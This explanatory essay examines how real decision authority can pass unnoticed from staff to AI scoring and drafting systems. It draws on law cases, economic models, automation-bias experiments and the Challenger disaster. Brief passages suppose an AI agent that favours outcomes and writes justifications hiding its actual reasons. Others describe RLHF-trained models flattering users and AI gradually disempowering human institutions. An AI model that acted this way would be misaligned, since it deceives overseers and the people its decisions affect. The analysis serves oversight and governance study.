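# Can opaque organisations notice when AI has taken over their decisions?

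## What does it mean for decisions to move to an AI system unnoticed?

Many organisations use software that scores, ranks or recommends, and leave the final decision to a person. Every outcome then has a person's name on it, however much or little that person contributed. Over time, the software's output may come to determine nearly every result while the signatures, job titles and rules stay the same, and the people in charge may still believe that their staff decide. The subject draws on AI governance, data protection law and the study of bureaucracy.

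In an invented example, a benefits office employs forty officers, each with the legal right to grant or refuse a claim. Some years ago the office bought a system that scores every application for the risk that the claimant is not entitled to the money. According to the manual, the score is one factor among several. In the first year, officers went against it in one case out of five. Then caseloads grew, experienced staff left, and new officers learned the job with the score already on the screen. By the fourth year, officers went against it in one case out of fifty. An officer still signs every refusal, and if a minister asks the director who decides claims, the director will sincerely answer that the officers do.

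Nobody in this example lied, broke a rule or formally chose to let the system decide. Agreement forty-nine times out of fifty doesn't settle whether it does, because officers who read every file carefully would agree with a very accurate score just as often. The score controls the outcome if the officer would have signed whichever way it pointed, but the officer controls it if they would have noticed that a different score on the same claim did not fit the file. The office cannot tell which is true, because nobody recorded what officers thought before they saw the score.

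Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. The next section sets out economists' formal model of how the two become separated. Here, a shift of authority means that real authority moves from people to an automated system while formal authority stays where it was. Such a separation is not sinister in itself. A head of department who signs whatever a trusted deputy drafts has also given up real authority, but she usually knows it and can take it back. The benefits office is different because its director does not know he has lost real authority. Undetected AI influence is an AI system's effect on decisions when the people responsible for them do not know of that effect or greatly underestimate it. The director signed the contract for the system, so he knows it is in use, but he greatly underestimates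 its effect on the office's decisions.

### Whether an organisation can read itself

The office lacks what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments made the societies they ruled legible, or readable from the centre, through permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land surveys. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he explained the idea through names. Local ways of naming people and places work very well for neighbours, who already know whom they mean. State naming serves an official "stranger", who has to pick out the right person without local knowledge and use the same method in many localities.

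Before such reforms, rulers knew very little about their subjects' numbers, wealth or harvests. A passage from Scott in Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010) gives two reasons. The more fragmented their sources were, the less officials knew, and the sources were fragmented because every district had its own bushel and ell. Local elites also deliberately kept things opaque to guard against interference from above.

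Scott wrote about officials trying to understand villages, but the same question applies to people trying to understand their own ministry, hospital or bank. Here, legibility means how easily an organisation's leaders, staff or overseers can find out what it does, who decides and on what grounds. Illegibility is the lack of it, whether from complexity, poor records, secrecy or a wish not to know. Both of Scott's reasons also apply within organisations. In the benefits office, the supplier knows how the score works, the IT department knows when the supplier last changed it, the officers know how they use it, and the director knows the manual. Opacity can also be deliberate, since an officer with a weekly target has no reason to tell anyone that she has stopped reading files.

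The analogy is loose in one respect. Scott's central officials wanted to see, and it was other people who obstructed them. Inside an organisation the same person can be on both sides: a director who has promised parliament that a human reviews every claim may prefer not to look too closely. Scott's stranger remains a good test all the same. Could an auditor who has never set foot in the office work out from its records who, or what, refused a particular claim? (Scott meant much of his book as a warning about what governments destroyed when they made societies legible, and that warning has its place later.)

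### Three ways for influence to stay out of sight

The benefits office came to rely on its system gradually. Everyone there knows that the system exists, but not how much it influences decisions. Reliance alone does not prove that the office has lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in the everyday use of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), distinguishes disempowerment from deference. That seems right, since a doctor who defers to a good laboratory test has not lost control of the diagnosis. The study also describes a more uncomfortable possibility, that teams of people and AI may produce work that departs from the values people would have applied on their own, and may still outcompete those people because they are faster or more capable. An organisation in that position would get no warning from its performance figures, because measures such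 as the benefits office's weekly count of cleared claims would improve.

The situation is different when staff use AI without disclosing it. Suppose the office never bought a system, but officers paste case notes into a chatbot on their own phones and copy its reasoning into the refusal letter. The director doesn't know that any AI is involved, and has no contract to check or supplier to ask. Each officer knows that she uses the chatbot, but she may not know that thirty colleagues use it too, and that what look like forty separate judgements therefore all lean the same way.

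A person or an AI system may also hide the influence deliberately. A manager under pressure to save money might have the supplier lower the threshold for refusal and tell the officers that nothing has changed. Or an AI agent with access to the case files might favour certain outcomes because of its training, and write justifications that omit its actual reasons. The agent would have to be quite capable to do this, whereas the manager's scheme would work even if the system were no more sophisticated than a spreadsheet.

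An investigator would face a different task in each situation. Where reliance on AI has grown gradually, the records are incomplete but not falsified. Undisclosed use may leave no records inside the organisation, though staff could describe it if asked in a way that made it safe to answer. Concealment is harder to investigate because the records are false. All three can occur in the same organisation at once.

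### When a score is already a decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on how much influence a score must have before it counts as the decision. The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is generally called SCHUFA, after the company at its centre.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other firms with information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to calculate the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company told her that her score was 85.96%, as Nathan Genicot recounts in Verfassungsblog's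 *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it would not disclose which facts went into the calculation or how much each counted. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU court.

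The law in question was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation for a decision the bank made later.

The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden judges' findings about lenders. A lender "draws strongly" on the score, and too low a score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role of that kind, even though the bank makes the final choice.

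The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it would have decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because banks generally do not know how the score was produced. Under the ruling, credit scores that lenders rely on in this way are prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

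The "draws strongly" test is a very useful working definition of a shift of authority because it looks for the decision in what the recipient does with the score, whatever the official division of roles. Two lawyers, Boardman and Lölfing, call the court's factual premise questionable in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, because in their experience credit agencies' contracts typically insist that lenders weigh other factors too. But such contracts, like the manual in the invented office, are evidence about formal authority, not about how lenders use the scores. Boardman and Lölfing also say that a score which lenders do not rely on heavily would fall outside the ruling, and this follows from the court's own reasoning. Whether the ruling applies therefore depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score, which the EU court took from the Wiesbaden court's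 account and did not examine for itself.

Genicot points out that the same score can be a decision at one bank, which looks at nothing else, and only a piece of information at another. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and so before it can know which of these its score will be, which makes the law awkward to comply with. It also means that real authority depends on how an organisation uses the software. Two benefits offices could buy identical systems, and the system could end up making the decisions at only one of them.

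The test also leaves some things open. The Wiesbaden finding was about low scores and refusals. Genicot notes that many lenders automatically refuse applicants who score below a certain threshold but don't otherwise base their decisions on the score alone. A score can therefore have a lot of influence over refusals and little over approvals, and a single figure for how often staff follow the system would hide that difference. The test's wording also combines two different things, since "draws strongly" describes a cause and "in almost all cases" describes a frequency. The court did not need to separate them, but anyone who wants to know how the benefits office makes its decisions does.

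### Why it matters whether anyone notices

A shift of authority might be an improvement, since the score could well be fairer than the officers were, but people can only judge that if they know about the shift. A parliament that thinks officers decide will write appeal rules suited to the mistakes officers make. A claimant will dispute the officer's stated reasons, which did not produce the refusal, and nobody will test the system as a decision-maker because nobody thinks it is one. The shift also becomes harder to reverse, since officers who have not judged a claim unaided for years cannot simply resume. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where human control might shrink so subtly that nobody detects the change until authority has already gone.

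This is separate from the open dispute of November 2026 over whether people should ever knowingly hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought people often should. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that the company's chief executive denied holding any such view.

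*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the most ambitious case for worrying about unnoticed loss. It argues that humanity could lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. As AI does more of the work in the economy, culture and government, institutions need people less, and that need was part of what kept institutions serving them. A state that does not depend on its citizens' labour, for instance, has less reason to represent them. Losing influence in one area also leads to losses in others. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them, draft the laws and explain what existing law means, as in the benefits office example but across a whole country. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that people may keep nominal authority while ordinary competition reduces their effective influence, without any single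 misaligned act.

A serious objection is that people would notice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that limits the damage. They assume a society that does not reflect on what is happening to it, which he finds implausible given the historical record. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers contested the use of AI and demanded protective rules in 2023. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, adds that slow change leaves time to understand and respond, and that truthful AI assistants would tell the leaders who use them about the danger.

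One of the paper's authors replied to those notes in *Also very rough response*, asking why formal power should continue to give its holder real power at all. Officials have collected customs in the English monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present monarch has practically none of that power. Another participant replied that this history supports the other side, because kings noticed they were losing their powers. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. That reply is hard to fault as history. The monarchy does show that an office can keep its formal powers for centuries after losing the real ones, but it is a poor example of losing them unnoticed.

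Still, the objection is strongest where people can see both a loss and its cause. A weaver could see the loom, but a claimant turned down by the benefits office sees a letter with an officer's signature and no machine to blame. Jedlička holds that people respond to a technology as they interpret it, more than to the objective facts. If so, resistance needs something for people to interpret. A truthful assistant can report who decides only if somebody asks and the evidence exists. The objection therefore gives us reason to doubt that a whole society would slide into powerlessness without a struggle, but much less reason to doubt that one office, or a few thousand, could lose track of who decides. How much it reassures us about the larger scenario depends partly on whether organisations with ordinary records and motives notice that AI has taken over their decisions.

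## How can a system that only advises come to decide?

The officers in the invented benefits office could overrule the score on any claim. Over the years they almost stopped doing so, though no rule had changed. Economists have a model of how this happens between people. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) start from the familiar facts that shareholders have limited control over their boards, top executives may dominate those boards, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. They argue that control tends to go to whoever has the information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will usually prefer not to if the subordinate knows far more.

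### Why it can make sense to approve

In the model, a superior and an adviser have to pick one project from several, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them. The superior investigates, and with probability E she learns exactly what each project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser also investigates, and learns the same things with probability e. Both can improve their chances by working harder, but each further improvement takes more work than the last.

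The project that suits the superior best is worth B to her. The adviser has his own favourite, perhaps because it means less work or helps his career. On average, his favourite is worth αB to her, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1 and measures how far his choice also serves her.

Once both have investigated, the adviser makes a proposal if he has learned anything, and the superior chooses. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite and his advice makes no difference. If only he knows, she approves his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. If neither knows, they do nothing. The adviser therefore decides whenever he knows and she doesn't, which has probability (1 − E)e, although the superior always holds the formal right to decide.

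Suppose an officer with time and experience works out the answer to nine claims in ten, so E is 0.9, and her adviser does so for eight in ten. The probability that the adviser decides a claim is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If she has so many claims that E falls to 0.1, and her adviser knows the answer 99 times in a hundred, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior chooses E by deciding how hard to investigate, and her choice depends on how good the adviser is. Leaving aside the burden of her effort, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. A successful investigation gives her B, whereas trusting the adviser would have given her αeB on average, so her gain from raising E is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.9 and an adviser who knows the answer half the time, that figure is 0.55. When e rises to 0.99, it drops to 0.11, so she loses four-fifths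 of her reason to check even though the adviser's interests are no closer to hers. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.9 would bring her 0.44B with the weaker adviser and only 0.09B with the better one. If the extra work is a greater burden to her than that gain, she is right to skip it.

On this account, real authority can shift without anybody being lazy or dishonest. Overload and urgency make this more likely because they make investigation harder. So does dividing the superior's role among several people, since each then gets only part of the benefit of checking.

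A choice that is sensible for the officer may still be bad for the claimant. B is the value to the superior, so a family wrongly refused support counts only as far as she or her office cares. α is also an average, so at a value of 0.9 she has the same incentive to check whether every decision is slightly worse than the one she would have made, or nine in ten are perfect and the tenth is worthless.

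### What changes when the adviser is software

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and several of their assumptions fit software badly. In the model, an adviser who has learned nothing admits it, because a random proposal could turn out badly for him too. A scoring system typically returns a score for every claim, including claims it has no good basis for judging. If the officer approves these along with the rest, the system decides with probability 1 − E, whether or not its scores have a good basis. With E at 0.1 and e at 0.8, it decides 90 claims in 100, and 18 of those are guesses. An officer who realised this would approve less readily, so the problem is worst when she doesn't. Designers can build systems that decline to answer when the evidence is thin, but they have to choose to do so.

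The superior in the model also knows how good her adviser is and how closely his interests match hers. The benefits office has to work this out from experience, and the more often its officers follow the score, the fewer independent judgements it has to learn from.

In Aghion and Tirole's original model, a human adviser works harder when a superior interferes less, because his proposals are more likely to go through. They regard this initiative as the main benefit of giving up some control. A scoring system does not work harder when officers leave it alone, though its supplier might, depending on the contract. An office that stops checking software saves its officers' time, but gets little of the extra effort that a trusted deputy would have made.

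Another difference is the kind of information the adviser provides. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the superior can verify immediately and without effort, from soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. When information is hard, even a superior who knows nothing may get some use from her formal right to decide, because she can refuse to sign until the adviser proves that his proposal is not harmful. A score alone gives her nothing to verify. They also show that a well-informed subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's does better by withholding facts that would make checking easier for her. Software has no career to protect, but the company that sells it may have reasons to keep its workings private.

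### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

James March and Herbert Simon described a related process, which they called uncertainty absorption, in *Organizations* (1958). Somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Weick (2019), in *Evolving Reactions*, still counted the book as a durable foundation.

Suppose a caseworker notices two unexplained payments on a claimant's bank statement and writes "possible undeclared income". Her team leader's form has no box for "possible", so he ticks "undeclared income". The monthly report to the director then counts one more case of fraud. Nobody lied, but the report leaves out the caseworker's doubt. Without going back to the bank statement, the director cannot judge whether the conclusion is right, only whether he trusts the people it came from. This gives influence to whoever turns evidence into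 conclusions. Large organisations cannot do without such summaries, because their directors do not have time to read every bank statement.

A risk score is an extreme case because it reduces the whole file to one number in a single step. The caseworker may remember that she hesitated, and an inquiry can ask her about it, but a score of 0.81 shows no uncertainty unless the designers stored a measure of confidence and put it on the officer's screen. Text from a language model can be worse, since it may read just as smoothly when the file is weak. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning a poorly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows its original uncertainty. In the economists' model, both scores and generated text make it harder to become informed, because the officer has to rebuild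 the evidence before she can disagree with the conclusion.

### Three routes at the Chinese court

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to distinguish three ways that people who process information for a ruler can come to govern in the ruler's place. Emperors kept the final say throughout, but they could not see conditions across a vast territory for themselves or read all the paperwork it produced.

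One way is to penalise dissent. In the last years of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to know whether officials would back him in a revolt. The historian Sima Qian writes that he presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked those around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. Niu's point is that he showed everyone they could be punished for telling the truth, without deceiving anyone about the animal. After that, the emperor could no longer rely on what officials told him.

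The AI counterpart, for Niu, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds of answer they rate highly. If raters like to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with users even when they are wrong. A policymaker who asks about her preferred plan may then get a confident case for it and none of the counter-evidence. The parallel is loose, because Zhao Gao made officials side with him against the emperor, whereas a flattering model agrees with its user, who loses a source of correction but still chooses her own plan. Niu's article also contains a closer match. An employee who overrides the system and gets it wrong takes the blame alone, while one who follows it into the same error can blame the system. The benefits office might create the same effect without prosecuting anybody, simply by using a form that requires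 a written reason for disagreeing with the score but none for agreeing.

A second way is to control which documents arrive and when. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders to regional commanders because the civil service was too slow. These commissioners for privy affairs, the *shumishi*, gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others, so they had little need to forge anything. In Niu's illustration, a famine report has no effect on the decision to fight if it reaches the emperor after he has approved the campaign.

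Niu compares this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search program has selected. The program converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how closely they match, and passes on only the closest few. If it passes on ten, the user does not see the doctor's letter that ranked eleventh and has no reason to suspect it exists. This is a serious problem for the economists' picture, in which a superior at least knows whether she is informed. An officer can carefully read everything on her screen and still lack the fact that would have changed her mind.

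The third episode, from the Ming dynasty, shows the power of writing the default draft. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to take all executive power himself, and found that one person could not answer all the memorials from the provinces. The Grand Secretariat, which grew up to help, read each one and attached a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the draft or write another, yet the dynasty's official history records that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working out a different answer and writing it down.

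Language models now write such drafts. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American court case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Most commentary blamed one lawyer's incompetence. Niu sees a structural failure, because the brief was fluent and correctly formatted, and looking up every citation would have taken much more effort than accepting it. Both explanations can be true. A bad draft comes to light when it reaches a reader with a motive to check it. Here that reader was opposing counsel, who could not find the precedents, but a refused claimant rarely has a lawyer to check the decision.

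Niu chose these episodes because they keep the three mechanisms apart. They can show that a mechanism is possible but not how common it is today, and the article's cross-national statistics cover only how often AI failures become public. Separating the mechanisms is still useful because a single software product may now do the work of both the eunuchs and the secretaries. It can select the documents and draft the letter, so an officer who distrusts the draft will probably check it against documents the same product selected.

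### Do reviewers catch bad advice?

None of this would matter much if reviewers reliably noticed wrong recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other evidence that should have led to a different decision. Experimenters test for it by deliberately including some bad advice and counting how often people follow it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles and access to an AI assistant that was right on some and wrong on others. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. One of the three experiments, with 450 participants, tested a remedy: half of them earned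 a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. People still failed to reject most of the faulty advice, and no benefits officer works under those conditions, since she may never learn that a refusal was wrong.

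An organisation would pass a human the cases where the machine is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 such items, and the AI system was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw its two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but not nearly well enough to act as a safeguard.

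Other groups have resisted an AI's advice much better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in ten rounds each. The cadets answered within seconds, then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets also switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than as still in training (4.6%), whereas the description made almost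 no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Their own figures point to a simpler explanation, that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can do a task themselves have their own judgement to weigh against the advice, which is what a high E means in the economists' model.

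Doctors judging samples from their own field were also fairly steady in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

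These percentages measure something different from Shaw and Nave's 73.2%, so they are less reassuring than they look. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or already agreed with the doctor. The aircraft figures seem to have the same kind of denominator. The share of wrong recommendations that people followed must therefore be higher in both studies.

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own judgement probably matters too. Cadets and pathologists committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms that came with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when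 the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. None of these experiments varied only the order, so the claim that order matters is an inference from comparing very different studies. If it is right, the benefits office has the worse arrangement, since its newer officers have never seen a claim without a score beside it.

The radiologists also showed automation bias in their everyday work of reading mammograms, so it is hard to attribute their bias to a lack of motivation. In the older research, much of the effect may come from participants who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine relied on paid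 online workers with no stake in the answer.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, to compare how people respond to advice from an algorithm and the same advice from a human expert. They found no general automation bias: participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It did not reappear among the civil servants, whom the researchers tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

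This finding is compatible with the others, because people may defer to an algorithm no more than to a human expert and still defer too much to both. The cadets, too, changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. So the problem seems to be with advice in general, and AI makes it more serious mainly because one system advises every officer at once. With selective adherence, officers might also overrule the system for some groups of people and not for others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Green and Chen (2019) on whether to hold defendants before trial. Showing people a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

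Newer systems give reviewers more to look at than a score. An AI agent, for example, can show what it did at each step of a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checking such records missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. This is awkward for an organisation because managers hear about reviewers' confidence rather than their accuracy.

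Evidence also supports the prediction that a better adviser gets less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Aghion and Tirole's superior would behave the same way as e rises. A supplier who improves the system may therefore make the remaining errors less likely to be caught.

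The main weakness of the experiments is that they are short. The West Point survey took a median of twelve minutes, while the benefits office changed over four years. Evidence from real institutions over longer periods is scarcer and mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also mentions work by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. Experienced professionals with secure positions can evidently do this, but officers who learned the job from the screen may have no earlier habits to return to.

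### Decisions that nobody can answer for

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued from the earlier research that people cannot do what those policies ask. Worse, in his view, the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about designing oversight that works, but they also worry that a badly designed version creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

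In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) formalise this worry as a responsibility vacuum, which exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity. Someone has authority if the organisation recognises them as the person who makes the decision. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision rests on and how it might go wrong well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum can exist even if nobody broke a procedure.

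Romanchuk and Bondar study software development, where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a human approves the result. They compare the rate at which decisions arrive, G, with the rate at which a person can properly verify them, H. The same comparison works for the benefits office. An officer who needs 32 minutes to examine a claim can do fifteen in an eight-hour day. If sixty arrive, she has eight minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some threshold, which depends on the work, review stops affecting the decision altogether, and the reviewer relies on substitutes such as green ticks from the automated tests. They call this ritual review. The records do not reveal it, because an approval leaves the same entry whether the reviewer read the work carefully or only glanced at the ticks.

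Romanchuk and Bondar think that responding with more automated checks backfires. Each new check adds another tick to the screen but gives reviewers no extra time, so they spend more of their day on ticks and less on the code itself.

Romanchuk and Bondar's account of overload is persuasive, but they assert the sudden break at the threshold without demonstrating it. An officer with sixty claims could read fifteen properly and approve the other forty-five without doing so. Someone could then still answer for a quarter of the decisions, even if no outsider could tell which quarter. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that each decision needs its own signature and that the organisation values speed over depth, which makes this behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

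Read strictly, the definition also covers many decisions made before AI. When a minister signs what a trusted civil servant has drafted, only the minister has the authority to decide and only the civil servant understands the case. But an inquiry can call the civil servant, who can say what the evidence was and why it seemed sufficient. In the benefits office, the supplier can explain how the system works in general but has never seen the claim, and the officer who signed the refusal may only be able to say that the score was high.

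## Why do large organisations lose sight of who decides?

Suppose a minister orders an inquiry into one refusal at the benefits office. Besides the officer who signed it and the supplier, the inquiry would have to question the policy team that set the threshold for "high risk", the IT department that put the score at the top of the screen, the training manager who taught new officers to start with it, and the director who approved the contract. These last four could each truthfully say that they did not decide the claim.

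In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in a modern state, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means, and preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

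Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, responds to an excuse officials often make: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is more often true at work than in private life, because organisations can replace people. An officer who declined to follow the score might well see her claims go to a colleague who would follow it. But that colleague could make the same excuse, and so could the next, until nobody was responsible. Thompson therefore still counts the officer's signature as a cause of a claim's refusal if, with nobody ready to replace her, the claim could not have been refused without it.

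He writes about blame after something has gone wrong, not about noticing that authority has moved, but his account suggests why people would miss such a shift. Each of them sees a small change in their own part of the work, and nobody has the job of adding the changes together. Spreading authority can also protect an organisation, because more people can object, but they can only object to what they see. People rarely ask who was responsible until harm is visible, so an office that clears its claims on time may go for years without anyone asking.

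### How NASA came to accept a known fault

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between sections of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, but the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

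The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that the officials who approved the launch knew neither the recent history of the O-rings nor that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Yet NASA staff had completed every step of a four-level review that ran from the contractors up to the head of space flight. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after further damage, it placed a formal constraint on launches, which Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived for six flights in a row. The officials at the top two levels knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers, and several inches of review paperwork for Challenger's last flight did not mention the problem. Mulloy testified that everyone had known. The Commission replied that the top level had never learned from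 the reviews how serious the concern was.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. She had taken up the case because it looked like ordinary misconduct, with managers breaking rules to meet a schedule. She explained the disaster in a 1996 book and again in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

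One part of her explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something that their own standards once ruled out. The shuttle's design allowed for no O-ring erosion, but some appeared on the second flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated a safety margin and concluded that the seal could tolerate even more. That judgement became the precedent for the next one. Flights with little or no damage sometimes followed flights with a lot, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so common that it seemed normal.

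The other part is structural secrecy, where an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is from the people meant to oversee it, even if nobody intends this. NASA's top administrators relied on the project groups for engineering analysis. By the time an analysis reached them, the project groups had already judged the warning signs an acceptable risk, and the reviews that should have challenged this conclusion confirmed it. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the top officials had formal authority over the launch, but much of the real authority belonged to whoever decided what the O-ring evidence meant.

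Vaughan objects that the Commission blamed individual middle managers for "communication failures" that the organisation's structure had produced. Later events support her. NASA changed its rules, its reviews and many of its managers, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam insulation struck the wing at launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, notes that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk. But structure doesn't explain everything. On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places spent hours discussing the cold by telephone. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall centre, confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter to the next level was his. The structure left that decision to him, but he could have chosen to take the matter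 higher.

Before the O-ring accident, worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the problem. They wrote none before the foam accident, because NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-protection tiles from the design stage and treated it as a maintenance cost. Similarly, an organisation that introduces an AI scoring system as office equipment may later find no memos about the system's influence, because nobody classed it as something to worry about.

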